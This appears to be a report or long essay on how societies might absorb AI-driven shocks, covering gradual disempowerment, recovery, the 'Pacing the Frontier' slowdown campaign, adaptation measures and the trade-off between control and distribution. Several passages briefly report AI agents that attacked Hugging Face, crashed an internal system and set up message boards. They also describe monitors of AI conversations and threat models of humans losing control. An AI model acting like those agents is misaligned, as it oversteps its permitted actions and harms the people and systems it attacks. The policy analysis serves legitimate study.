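The argument in Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, doesn't require any shocks at all:

1. Economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human work and cooperation.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role, and competition pushes firms and governments to adopt it.
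3. Institutions that don't need people have less reason to serve them, and people have less power to insist.
4. The economy, culture and the state don't reliably correct one another. A company that gains from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on influencing laws and public opinion.

People would then permanently lose their influence over the future. They might be rich for a while, but Kulveit and colleagues think people could eventually struggle to afford land, energy and food as AI-run businesses outbid them. This loss of influence would be an existential catastrophe even if AI systems did exactly what their operators asked.

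The example offered for the third premise is states that live on oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less answerable to them. A government funded by taxes on AI companies might be in a similar position. It could pay everyone an income to replace lost wages, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed their taxes.

An unstable period could settle down and still lead to catastrophe. If a government used AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to stop a wave of riots, the streets would be calm again. But citizens would have lost the ability to threaten revolt, which has historically limited what rulers could do.

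The link between usefulness and political power is open to doubt. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments are careful about cutting their pensions. Norway has earned huge sums from oil since the 1970s and is still a democracy. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that the Norwegian state still needs most of its people to work, pay taxes and staff the police. Nobody has seen a state that didn't need this, so there is no direct evidence either way.

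The most doubtful claim is that the loss would be permanent. People would have to fail to protect themselves throughout the years when their votes and labour still counted. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen because each step would bring benefits and any country that held back would fall behind others. They give no probability of their own, but quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance of extinction through this kind of gradual loss of control at 50%. This is one person's judgement and is far above the survey medians for AI catastrophe.

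### The case for recovery

The opposing argument also has premises:

1. People notice harm and change their behaviour, rules and technology in response.
2. Accidents large enough to frighten people usually come before accidents large enough to destroy a society.
3. Societies have recovered from shocks much worse than anything AI has caused.

On this view, an unstable period would probably end in recovery. The case for recovery is stronger if adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect in *AI as Normal Technology*, because people would have more time to react.

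History strongly supports the third premise. Grey and Segerie list the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe, and the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people, as catastrophes that allowed recovery. West Germany and Japan were richer by the end of the 1950s than before the Second World War, even though the war had destroyed many of their cities.

But a society can suffer a catastrophe before it recovers. The Great Depression left about a quarter of American workers unemployed, and voters responded by electing a government that introduced deposit insurance and state pensions. In Germany, the Depression helped bring Hitler to power, and the country recovered only after the Second World War.

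Some societies also took centuries to recover. The palace kingdoms of Bronze Age Greece collapsed around 1200 BC, and the Greeks stopped writing for roughly 400 years. When they started again, they used an alphabet adapted from the Phoenicians, who had never stopped. Outside help made recovery easier, and a worldwide collapse would leave fewer outsiders to provide it. This supports Kasirzadeh's worry about connected systems better than Covid-19 does.

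The historical record is also biased, because nobody could have survived to record a human extinction. A long series of recoveries shows that people are resilient to the kinds of shock they have already faced. It is weaker evidence of how they would handle a shock that also changes who holds power, or one that comes from systems more capable than people.

### Do warnings lead to lasting safeguards?

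Visible accidents have sometimes led to rules that lasted for generations. In 1937 a poisonous liquid medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe before selling them, and they still have to. In 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing 128 people. Two years later Congress created the agency that still regulates American aviation.

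Financial safeguards have been less durable. After the 2008 crisis, Congress imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets, but in 2018 it raised the main threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, with about $209 billion, was below the new threshold when it failed in 2023, though tighter supervision might not have saved it.

The difference seems to depend partly on who benefits from safety rules. Airlines lose customers if people are afraid to fly, so they have their own reasons to keep the rules, while banks can profit for years from looser ones before anything goes wrong. Old rules also work only if the danger stays similar enough, as it largely has in aviation. AI looks closer to finance on both counts, because AI companies gain from moving fast and their technology changes quickly.

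So far, the AI incidents of 2026 have led to short pauses, better monitoring and a lawsuit. It is too early to know which changes will last. California and New York passed their safety laws before the attack on Hugging Face, so the attack can't have prompted them.

Hobbhahn expects many warnings to fail. In his story, accidents happen regularly and some kill people, but each does little harm compared with AI's benefits, so companies keep releasing stronger systems. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment* (2026) adds that governments tend to concentrate on visible minor problems and neglect serious but less visible ones. The drug and aviation laws are counterexamples to these arguments about how institutions behave. But the arguments are more convincing for gradual disempowerment, which might never produce an accident for anyone to investigate.

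Even warnings that work might not restore calm. Suppose that more capable AI doubles the frequency of shocks each year, but each shock leads to safeguards that make later ones 10% less frequent. The frequency stops changing when there are *n* shocks a year, where

2 × 0.9ⁿ = 1

This gives about 6.6 shocks a year. If recovery takes three months, the next shock has an 81% chance of arriving before recovery from the last is complete. If each shock instead led to a 30% reduction, the frequency would settle at about 1.9 a year and the chance of such an overlap would be 38%. In this model, the world could settle into permanent disruption even though people learn from every shock and never forget. Whether it does depends on how much they learn from each shock compared with how fast the danger grows.

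### Do gradual scenarios leave out resistance?

In August 2026 the Czech philosopher Petr Jedlička published a critique of Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's scenarios. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that both leave out the social mechanisms on which the outcome depends. His argument is roughly this:

1. People don't just suffer the effects of a technology. They interpret it, organise for or against it, and sometimes fight over it, as the Luddites and the Swing rioters did.
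2. These reactions can slow a technology down or change how people use it, and they differ between places such as the United States, China and the European Union.
3. The gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the danger worse, but no feedback that reduces it.

He concludes that a smooth slide into collapse or disempowerment is unlikely, and that the future will probably branch in several directions.

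Jedlička also proposes the idea of a "social singularity", the point at which reactions to the *expected* arrival of superintelligence become strong enough to redirect AI, even if superintelligence hasn't arrived. He compares such expectations to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Predictions about AI could also have the opposite effect if they frightened people into preventing the predicted outcome.

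Some recent evidence supports him. Opposition to data centres, for example, grew before AI had caused large-scale job losses, so a forecast that leaves out such reactions is already incomplete.

But the scenarios discuss conflict more than Jedlička suggests. Kasirzadeh describes riots and citizens who resist surveillance, and her diagram of rising risk allows for local recoveries. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and resist, and argue that AI could help a state predict and suppress unrest. Jedlička is still right in a narrower sense, because in Kasirzadeh's account resistance mostly provokes more surveillance and disorder, and Kulveit and colleagues say little about when it would succeed.

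Adding conflict to these scenarios doesn't necessarily make them less dangerous. Jedlička accepts that a failed uprising could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that past recoveries don't guarantee another. More resistance makes a quiet loss of power less likely, but it could cause the kind of chaos Hobbhahn fears. Differences between countries don't necessarily reduce the danger either, because countries that restrict AI could lose influence to those that don't. Jedlička's paper identifies mechanisms that could change the outcome, but doesn't estimate how strong they are or when each would matter.

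The outcome may depend most on when the instability happens. The army put down the Swing riots of 1830, in which English farm labourers destroyed threshing machines, but the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that the machines didn't return on their old scale afterwards. Farmers lived among the labourers and still needed them for most other work. Strikes, protests and refusals are similarly most effective while employers and governments still need people. Some instability early in the transition could therefore prevent gradual disempowerment later, if people win lasting protections before they lose their leverage.

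### Which shocks can societies recover from?

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, a catastrophe isn't existential if humans survive, keep or regain enough capacity to build a viable civilisation, and still have a real say in its future. By this standard, a society could recover without returning to its old way of life. It could also meet the first two conditions but leave humans without a real say in their future.

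The arguments and historical cases suggest six features that make recovery easier or harder:

| Feature | Easier to recover from | Harder to recover from |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Someone can stop the cause, as CrowdStrike did by withdrawing its faulty update | The cause keeps spreading, like a virus or copies of a dangerous open-weight model |
| Outside help | Some regions or systems still work | Everything fails together |
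| Time | The next shock comes after most repairs | The next shock comes during them |
| Means of repair | Backups and skilled people don't depend on what failed | The repair tools run on the same failed network |
| Understanding | People can find out what happened and mostly agree on it | Records are unreliable and people blame one another |
| Power to change course | People can replace leaders and reverse decisions | Leaders no longer need anyone's cooperation |

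The table leaves out the size of the initial harm because size alone is a poor guide to whether an unstable period would settle down. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but laboratories, governments and most supply chains kept working, and scientists identified the virus within weeks. A country could take longer to recover from an attack that did less initial harm but destroyed both its payment systems and their backups.

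A society's power to change course matters most, because it affects all the other factors. People who still have it can build backups, ban a dangerous product or remove a government that ignored warnings. Without it, even a society with no deaths and no visible crisis might be unable to recover. Most of the shocks AI seems likely to cause in the next few years, such as cyberattacks, market crashes and waves of layoffs, would leave that power largely intact. They would become much more dangerous if they came faster than people could repair the damage, or if a government used them to justify putting its police, army and civil service under AI systems that only it controlled.

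## What would help societies absorb rapid change?

A society can cope with a lot of disruption if it repairs the damage from one shock before the next arrives. It can improve its chances by slowing the change down, making each shock smaller, or recovering faster.

In the earlier example, AI doubles the frequency of shocks every year, but people learn from each one. By a rough calculation, the frequency settles at about 6.6 a year, with an 81% chance that the next shock arrives before recovery from the last is complete. If AI improved half as fast, so that the frequency doubled every two years, it would settle at 3.3 a year and the chance would fall to 56%. Halving the recovery time, through smaller shocks or quicker repairs, would also lower the chance to 56%. But slowing AI requires agreement between competing companies and governments, whereas a hospital can make backups on its own.

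### The campaign to slow AI down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It gained more than 1,300 signatures within days, according to Willison (2026). The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that the world might need more time, that competition stops any company or country from slowing alone, and that nobody has built the means to slow down together.

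Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies, according to Infobae's *Empleados de OpenAI, Anthropic y Google piden poder frenar la inteligencia artificial* (2026). Support was broad but not very strong. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes one signatory at Google who signed because he preferred a plan to panic, even though he thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good.

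Amodei went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that companies should slow down now, because AI was increasingly building its own successors and because a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could do catastrophic damage. He had seen little point in a slowdown in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He now thinks that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

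1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

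Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind all expressed support for the Anthropic CEO's plan to slow the AI industry down. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised to let evaluators in. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, xAI's Elon Musk qualified his support, saying that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. President Trump rejected the plan, and China's Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance.

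### What had changed by December

The first step has made the most progress. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that since mid-October, six METR researchers have had access similar to employees' to Anthropic's new models. The other two have led to a voluntary White House accord and the US–China dialogue, but no binding limit on the pace of AI. Anthropic and its competitors have kept announcing more powerful models.

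On 30 November Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a law for the leading companies. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before releasing it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block their training, internal use or release.
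- All leading companies would have to accept embedded evaluators.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work.
- Regulators could stop models from passing certain levels of capability unless safety had improved to match. Amodei didn't propose specific levels.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker, 14-day version of the waiting period. Suppose a company takes 120 days to produce a new model and can't start on the next until the wait is over. A 14-day wait would slow the company by about 10%, and a 90-day wait by about 43%. The true effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models during the wait.

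Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security. Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them. A law would be more durable, and the new Democratic majority in Congress makes one more likely, but Trump could veto it.

### Delayed benefits, rivals and enforcement

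Slowing AI would also delay its benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would result in 6 million more deaths. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would mean about 820 million deaths. Counting only these deaths, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of such a disaster by more than about 0.7 percentage points. Nobody can measure a change that small, so people who agree on the other numbers could still disagree about the delay.

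Delay helps only if people use the time well. Altman said on a podcast that pacing might give society time "to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak is less confident. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, he points out that governments reacted quickly to Covid-19 but slowly to climate change, and says AI might be more like climate change. He sees a stronger case for giving more time to safety researchers than to society.

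Rivals may not slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his signature that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", as quoted in Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*. Anthropic's six-week delay is a small counterexample. The company's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, but a delay of a year would be a much harder test.

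China is the larger problem for any slowdown. Amodei wants to combine a slowdown with restrictions on the chips that China can buy, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The restrictions would make it safer for American companies to slow down, but they would also give the Chinese government a reason to see the whole plan as hostile. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* instead proposes a United Nations process on verification, with a large role for the countries most exposed to cyberattacks and biological weapons. That might seem fairer to China, but the United States would have to accept it too.

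Even a willing government would find a slowdown hard to enforce. Barak notes that a company might disguise training a new model as running an old one, and that safety research can look a lot like research to make AI more capable. Evaluators embedded in AI companies would help with this, but they would need someone with the power to act on their warnings quickly. In banking, the precedent Amodei cites, supervisors can find problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved warnings against it.

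People also disagree about who should set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself, especially on the advice of the company that is winning. Barak similarly warns that a pause could protect the current leaders, just as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that had already tested nuclear weapons. By November, Amodei also thought self-regulation was insufficient. He and Karpf now disagree more about how much influence Amodei should have over a law than about whether there should be one.

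### Avoid, defend, remedy

Restrictions on developers also become less effective as AI gets cheaper. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing power in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. At that rate, an ability that costs $100 million to develop today would cost $1 million in four years, and far more people could afford it than any regulator could supervise.

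Bernardi and colleagues therefore want society to adapt as well, which they define as reducing the harm from a given AI ability without changing who has it. They divide the path to harm into five stages: someone develops an ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Adaptation deals with the last three. People can make dangerous uses harder or riskier to attempt (avoidance), stop them from causing the initial harm (defence), or limit the wider effects (remedy).

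AI-assisted fraud shows how this works. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after joining a video call with AI-generated fakes of the company's finance chief and several colleagues.

| Stage | What happened | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Criminals imitated executives | Avoidance: publish fewer staff details, and prosecute fraudsters across borders |
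| Initial harm | An employee sent the money | Defence: ring back on a known number, and require a second person to approve large payments |
| Wider effects | The company lost the money | Remedy: freeze the receiving accounts, and insure against the loss |

The total loss is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed, the average amount stolen and the share of that money that nobody recovers. If AI triples the number of attempts and doubles their success rate, losses rise sixfold. Avoidance, defence and remedy can together offset this rise even if none of them works especially well. If each halves one of these factors, losses fall to an eighth of this higher level, 25% less than before AI.

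However, Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about whether their example measures work. One of these is training staff to spot fraudulent emails. Grant Ho and colleagues tested such training on more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system in 2023, and found that it reduced the rate at which people fell for fake messages by only 1.7%. Physical security keys, which people plug in to log on, have a much better record. Google said in 2018 that nobody had successfully phished any of its more than 85,000 employees since it began requiring the keys in early 2017. That is the company's own account, but the difference makes sense, because a key doesn't depend on a busy person noticing something odd. A key wouldn't have stopped the Arup fraud, though, because the employee made the payments willingly.

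Fast remedies can work too. In 2023 the FBI's recovery team helped banks freeze $538 million of the $758 million lost in about 3,000 cases. The frozen money equaled only about 4% of the online crime losses reported that year, because freezing works only if the victim reports the fraud before the money moves on.

### Income support that grows with unemployment

Unemployment benefits help people who lose their jobs, and they expand automatically to some extent because more people claim them in a recession. Most American states pay them for up to 26 weeks, and a joint federal-state programme adds 13 or 20 weeks if a state's unemployment rate passes certain levels. Anything more generous usually needs a new law, which is slow to pass. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

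Legislators can avoid this delay by deciding in advance. The economist Claudia Sahm proposed in 2019 that the government send people money whenever the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low over the previous 12 months. By contrast, Congress gave unemployed people an extra $600 a week early in the pandemic but let the payments expire in July 2020, when unemployment was still above 10%.

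There is good evidence that unemployment benefits can stop job losses from turning into a financial crisis. Joanne Hsu, David Matsa and Brian Melzer compared American states with different benefits after 2008, and estimated that the expansion of benefits prevented more than 1.3 million home repossessions. Larger benefits would directly weaken the link between lost jobs and failing mortgages in Citrini and Shah's scenario. But Congress passed most of that expansion at the time, so the estimate is evidence that larger benefits help, and doesn't show whether benefits that increase automatically would too.

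Existing unemployment insurance is poorly suited to AI's effects on jobs in at least two ways. First, people who have never had a job usually can't claim it, and the clearest sign of trouble so far is that employers are hiring fewer young people. Second, the benefits replace little of a professional's income. Florida has long capped them at $275 a week, less than a tenth of a $150,000 salary.

The need for larger government payments depends on how fast jobs disappear. The economist Daron Acemoglu told Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within a decade. The present system could probably absorb a loss that gradual. If the same loss happened in one year, about 16 million Americans would lose their jobs, and the government would need much larger payments ready to start. Retraining couldn't replace these payments, because economists expect it to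 raise labor force participation by about one percentage point at most.

### Backups that don't fail together

Backups shorten recovery, but only if they survive the original shock. In June 2017, malicious software spread through the shipping company Maersk's computers and destroyed nearly every copy of the directory that controlled access to its network. The copies served as backups for one another, so Maersk lost almost all its backups of the directory at once. One copy in Ghana survived because a power cut had disconnected it before the attack. Maersk used it to help rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days, but still lost up to $300 million.

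AI could make shared failures like this more common, for instance if many hospitals relied on the same AI system to run both their networks and their repairs. Bernardi and colleagues recommend separating critical systems from one another and practising repairs in advance.

The hospital network that was attacked every month and needed six weeks to recover from each attack would never get back to normal. If offline backups cut its recovery time to ten days, it would work normally about two-thirds of the time, even with just as many attacks.

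### Reporting incidents before they get worse

Incident reports help people who weren't involved protect themselves. In 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. The US government set one up in 1976, and pilots can still use it to report mistakes confidentially. Flying has become much safer since then, though better aircraft, training and air traffic control also contributed, so it's hard to say how much the reports achieved.

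Fast incident reporting matters more for AI than it did for aviation. California gives AI companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Anthropic has also proposed a 15-day limit for reporting serious security incidents, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

The Hugging Face attack shows why a 15-day deadline could be too slow. If the 15 days had started when OpenAI's agents crashed an internal system on 4 July, the deadline would have been 19 July, six days after the attack ended. A 72-hour deadline would have passed before the agents set up their second message board. However, the crash probably wouldn't have been reportable under either rule, because it hadn't harmed anyone. As in aviation, the most useful reports may be about near misses.

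Companies have a reason to keep quiet, because California's lawsuit relies partly on what OpenAI admitted about its agents. A confidential reporting system could encourage more reports, but it would also make it harder for the public to hold companies responsible.

### Does resilience matter if extinction comes first?

In January 2026 Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked experts what would make people and institutions resilient to AI, and published more than 200 of their essays. Some rejected the premise. Krueger (2026), an AI safety researcher in Montreal, objected that the questions assumed humans would still exist. He thinks extinction or complete disempowerment could be more likely than not, and that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". He wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Stiennon (2026), who used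 to work at OpenAI, also puts international limits first, and hopes society will be resilient afterwards.

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders agree that slowing down isn't enough and have a bill to outlaw superintelligence permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei opposes stopping entirely because he thinks that authoritarian states would carry on and that careful companies can build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the second point more than he argues for it.

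Krueger is right that no backup would help if everyone were dead, which is a reason to put prevention ahead of resilience when the two compete. But they often don't compete. A hospital can buy backup generators without using up anything diplomats need to negotiate a ban. Even if the chance of extinction were 60%, resilience would matter in the other 40% of futures. Stiennon himself expects the AI that existed in January 2026 to transform the world over several years without further improvement, so people would need to adapt even if a ban succeeded.

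Resilience could also prevent some of the outcomes Krueger fears. *Gradual Disempowerment*, which he co-wrote, describes how people could lose control because institutions stop needing them. Strong courts, a free press and a voting public are forms of resilience that would make this less likely. They would do much less against a superintelligent system that seized control in a week, so his objection is strongest in that case.

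### Control against distribution

Barak mainly warns that a measure against one danger can make another worse. If governments restrict the best AI to a few trusted organisations, terrorists and criminals will find it harder to misuse. But those organisations gain power over everybody else, and a journalist investigating them has to work with weaker tools. If everyone has access, power is spread more evenly, but more people also have the means to carry out attacks.

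Companies already disagree about this balance. Anthropic did not sign a July 2026 industry letter on open-weight models, according to Willison, and published its own position three days later. It warned that criminals could misuse powerful models and wanted a crackdown on companies that copy the abilities of others' models on a large scale. It also said it had never called for a ban on open weights.

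Staged release is one compromise. A developer first gives a new model to people who can use it for defence, such as those who maintain widely used software, and to everyone else some months later. This helps if the defenders finish their repairs in time and the developer then widens access. If the developer never widens access, a few people keep permanent control of the model.

The conflict is clearest over privacy. Under zero data retention, an AI company deletes its customers' conversations immediately. This protects people against a government that wants to find its critics, because the company has no records to hand over. But it also protects someone designing a biological weapon, who could spread the work over 50 questions that each look like ordinary biology. A monitor probably wouldn't detect the plan from any single question, but it might if it kept all 50. Keeping the records would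 also deter attackers. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who would happily try an American model if the only risk was a refusal, but not if using it might expose the whole operation.

He suggests letting AI monitors read the conversations, with clear rules about what they may report, strict limits on how long they keep anything, and no access for humans. This would be better than either extreme if the rules stayed fixed. But a government that could secretly change the rules could tell the same monitors to look for political opponents instead of weapons, and they would search far more conversations than any human police force could.
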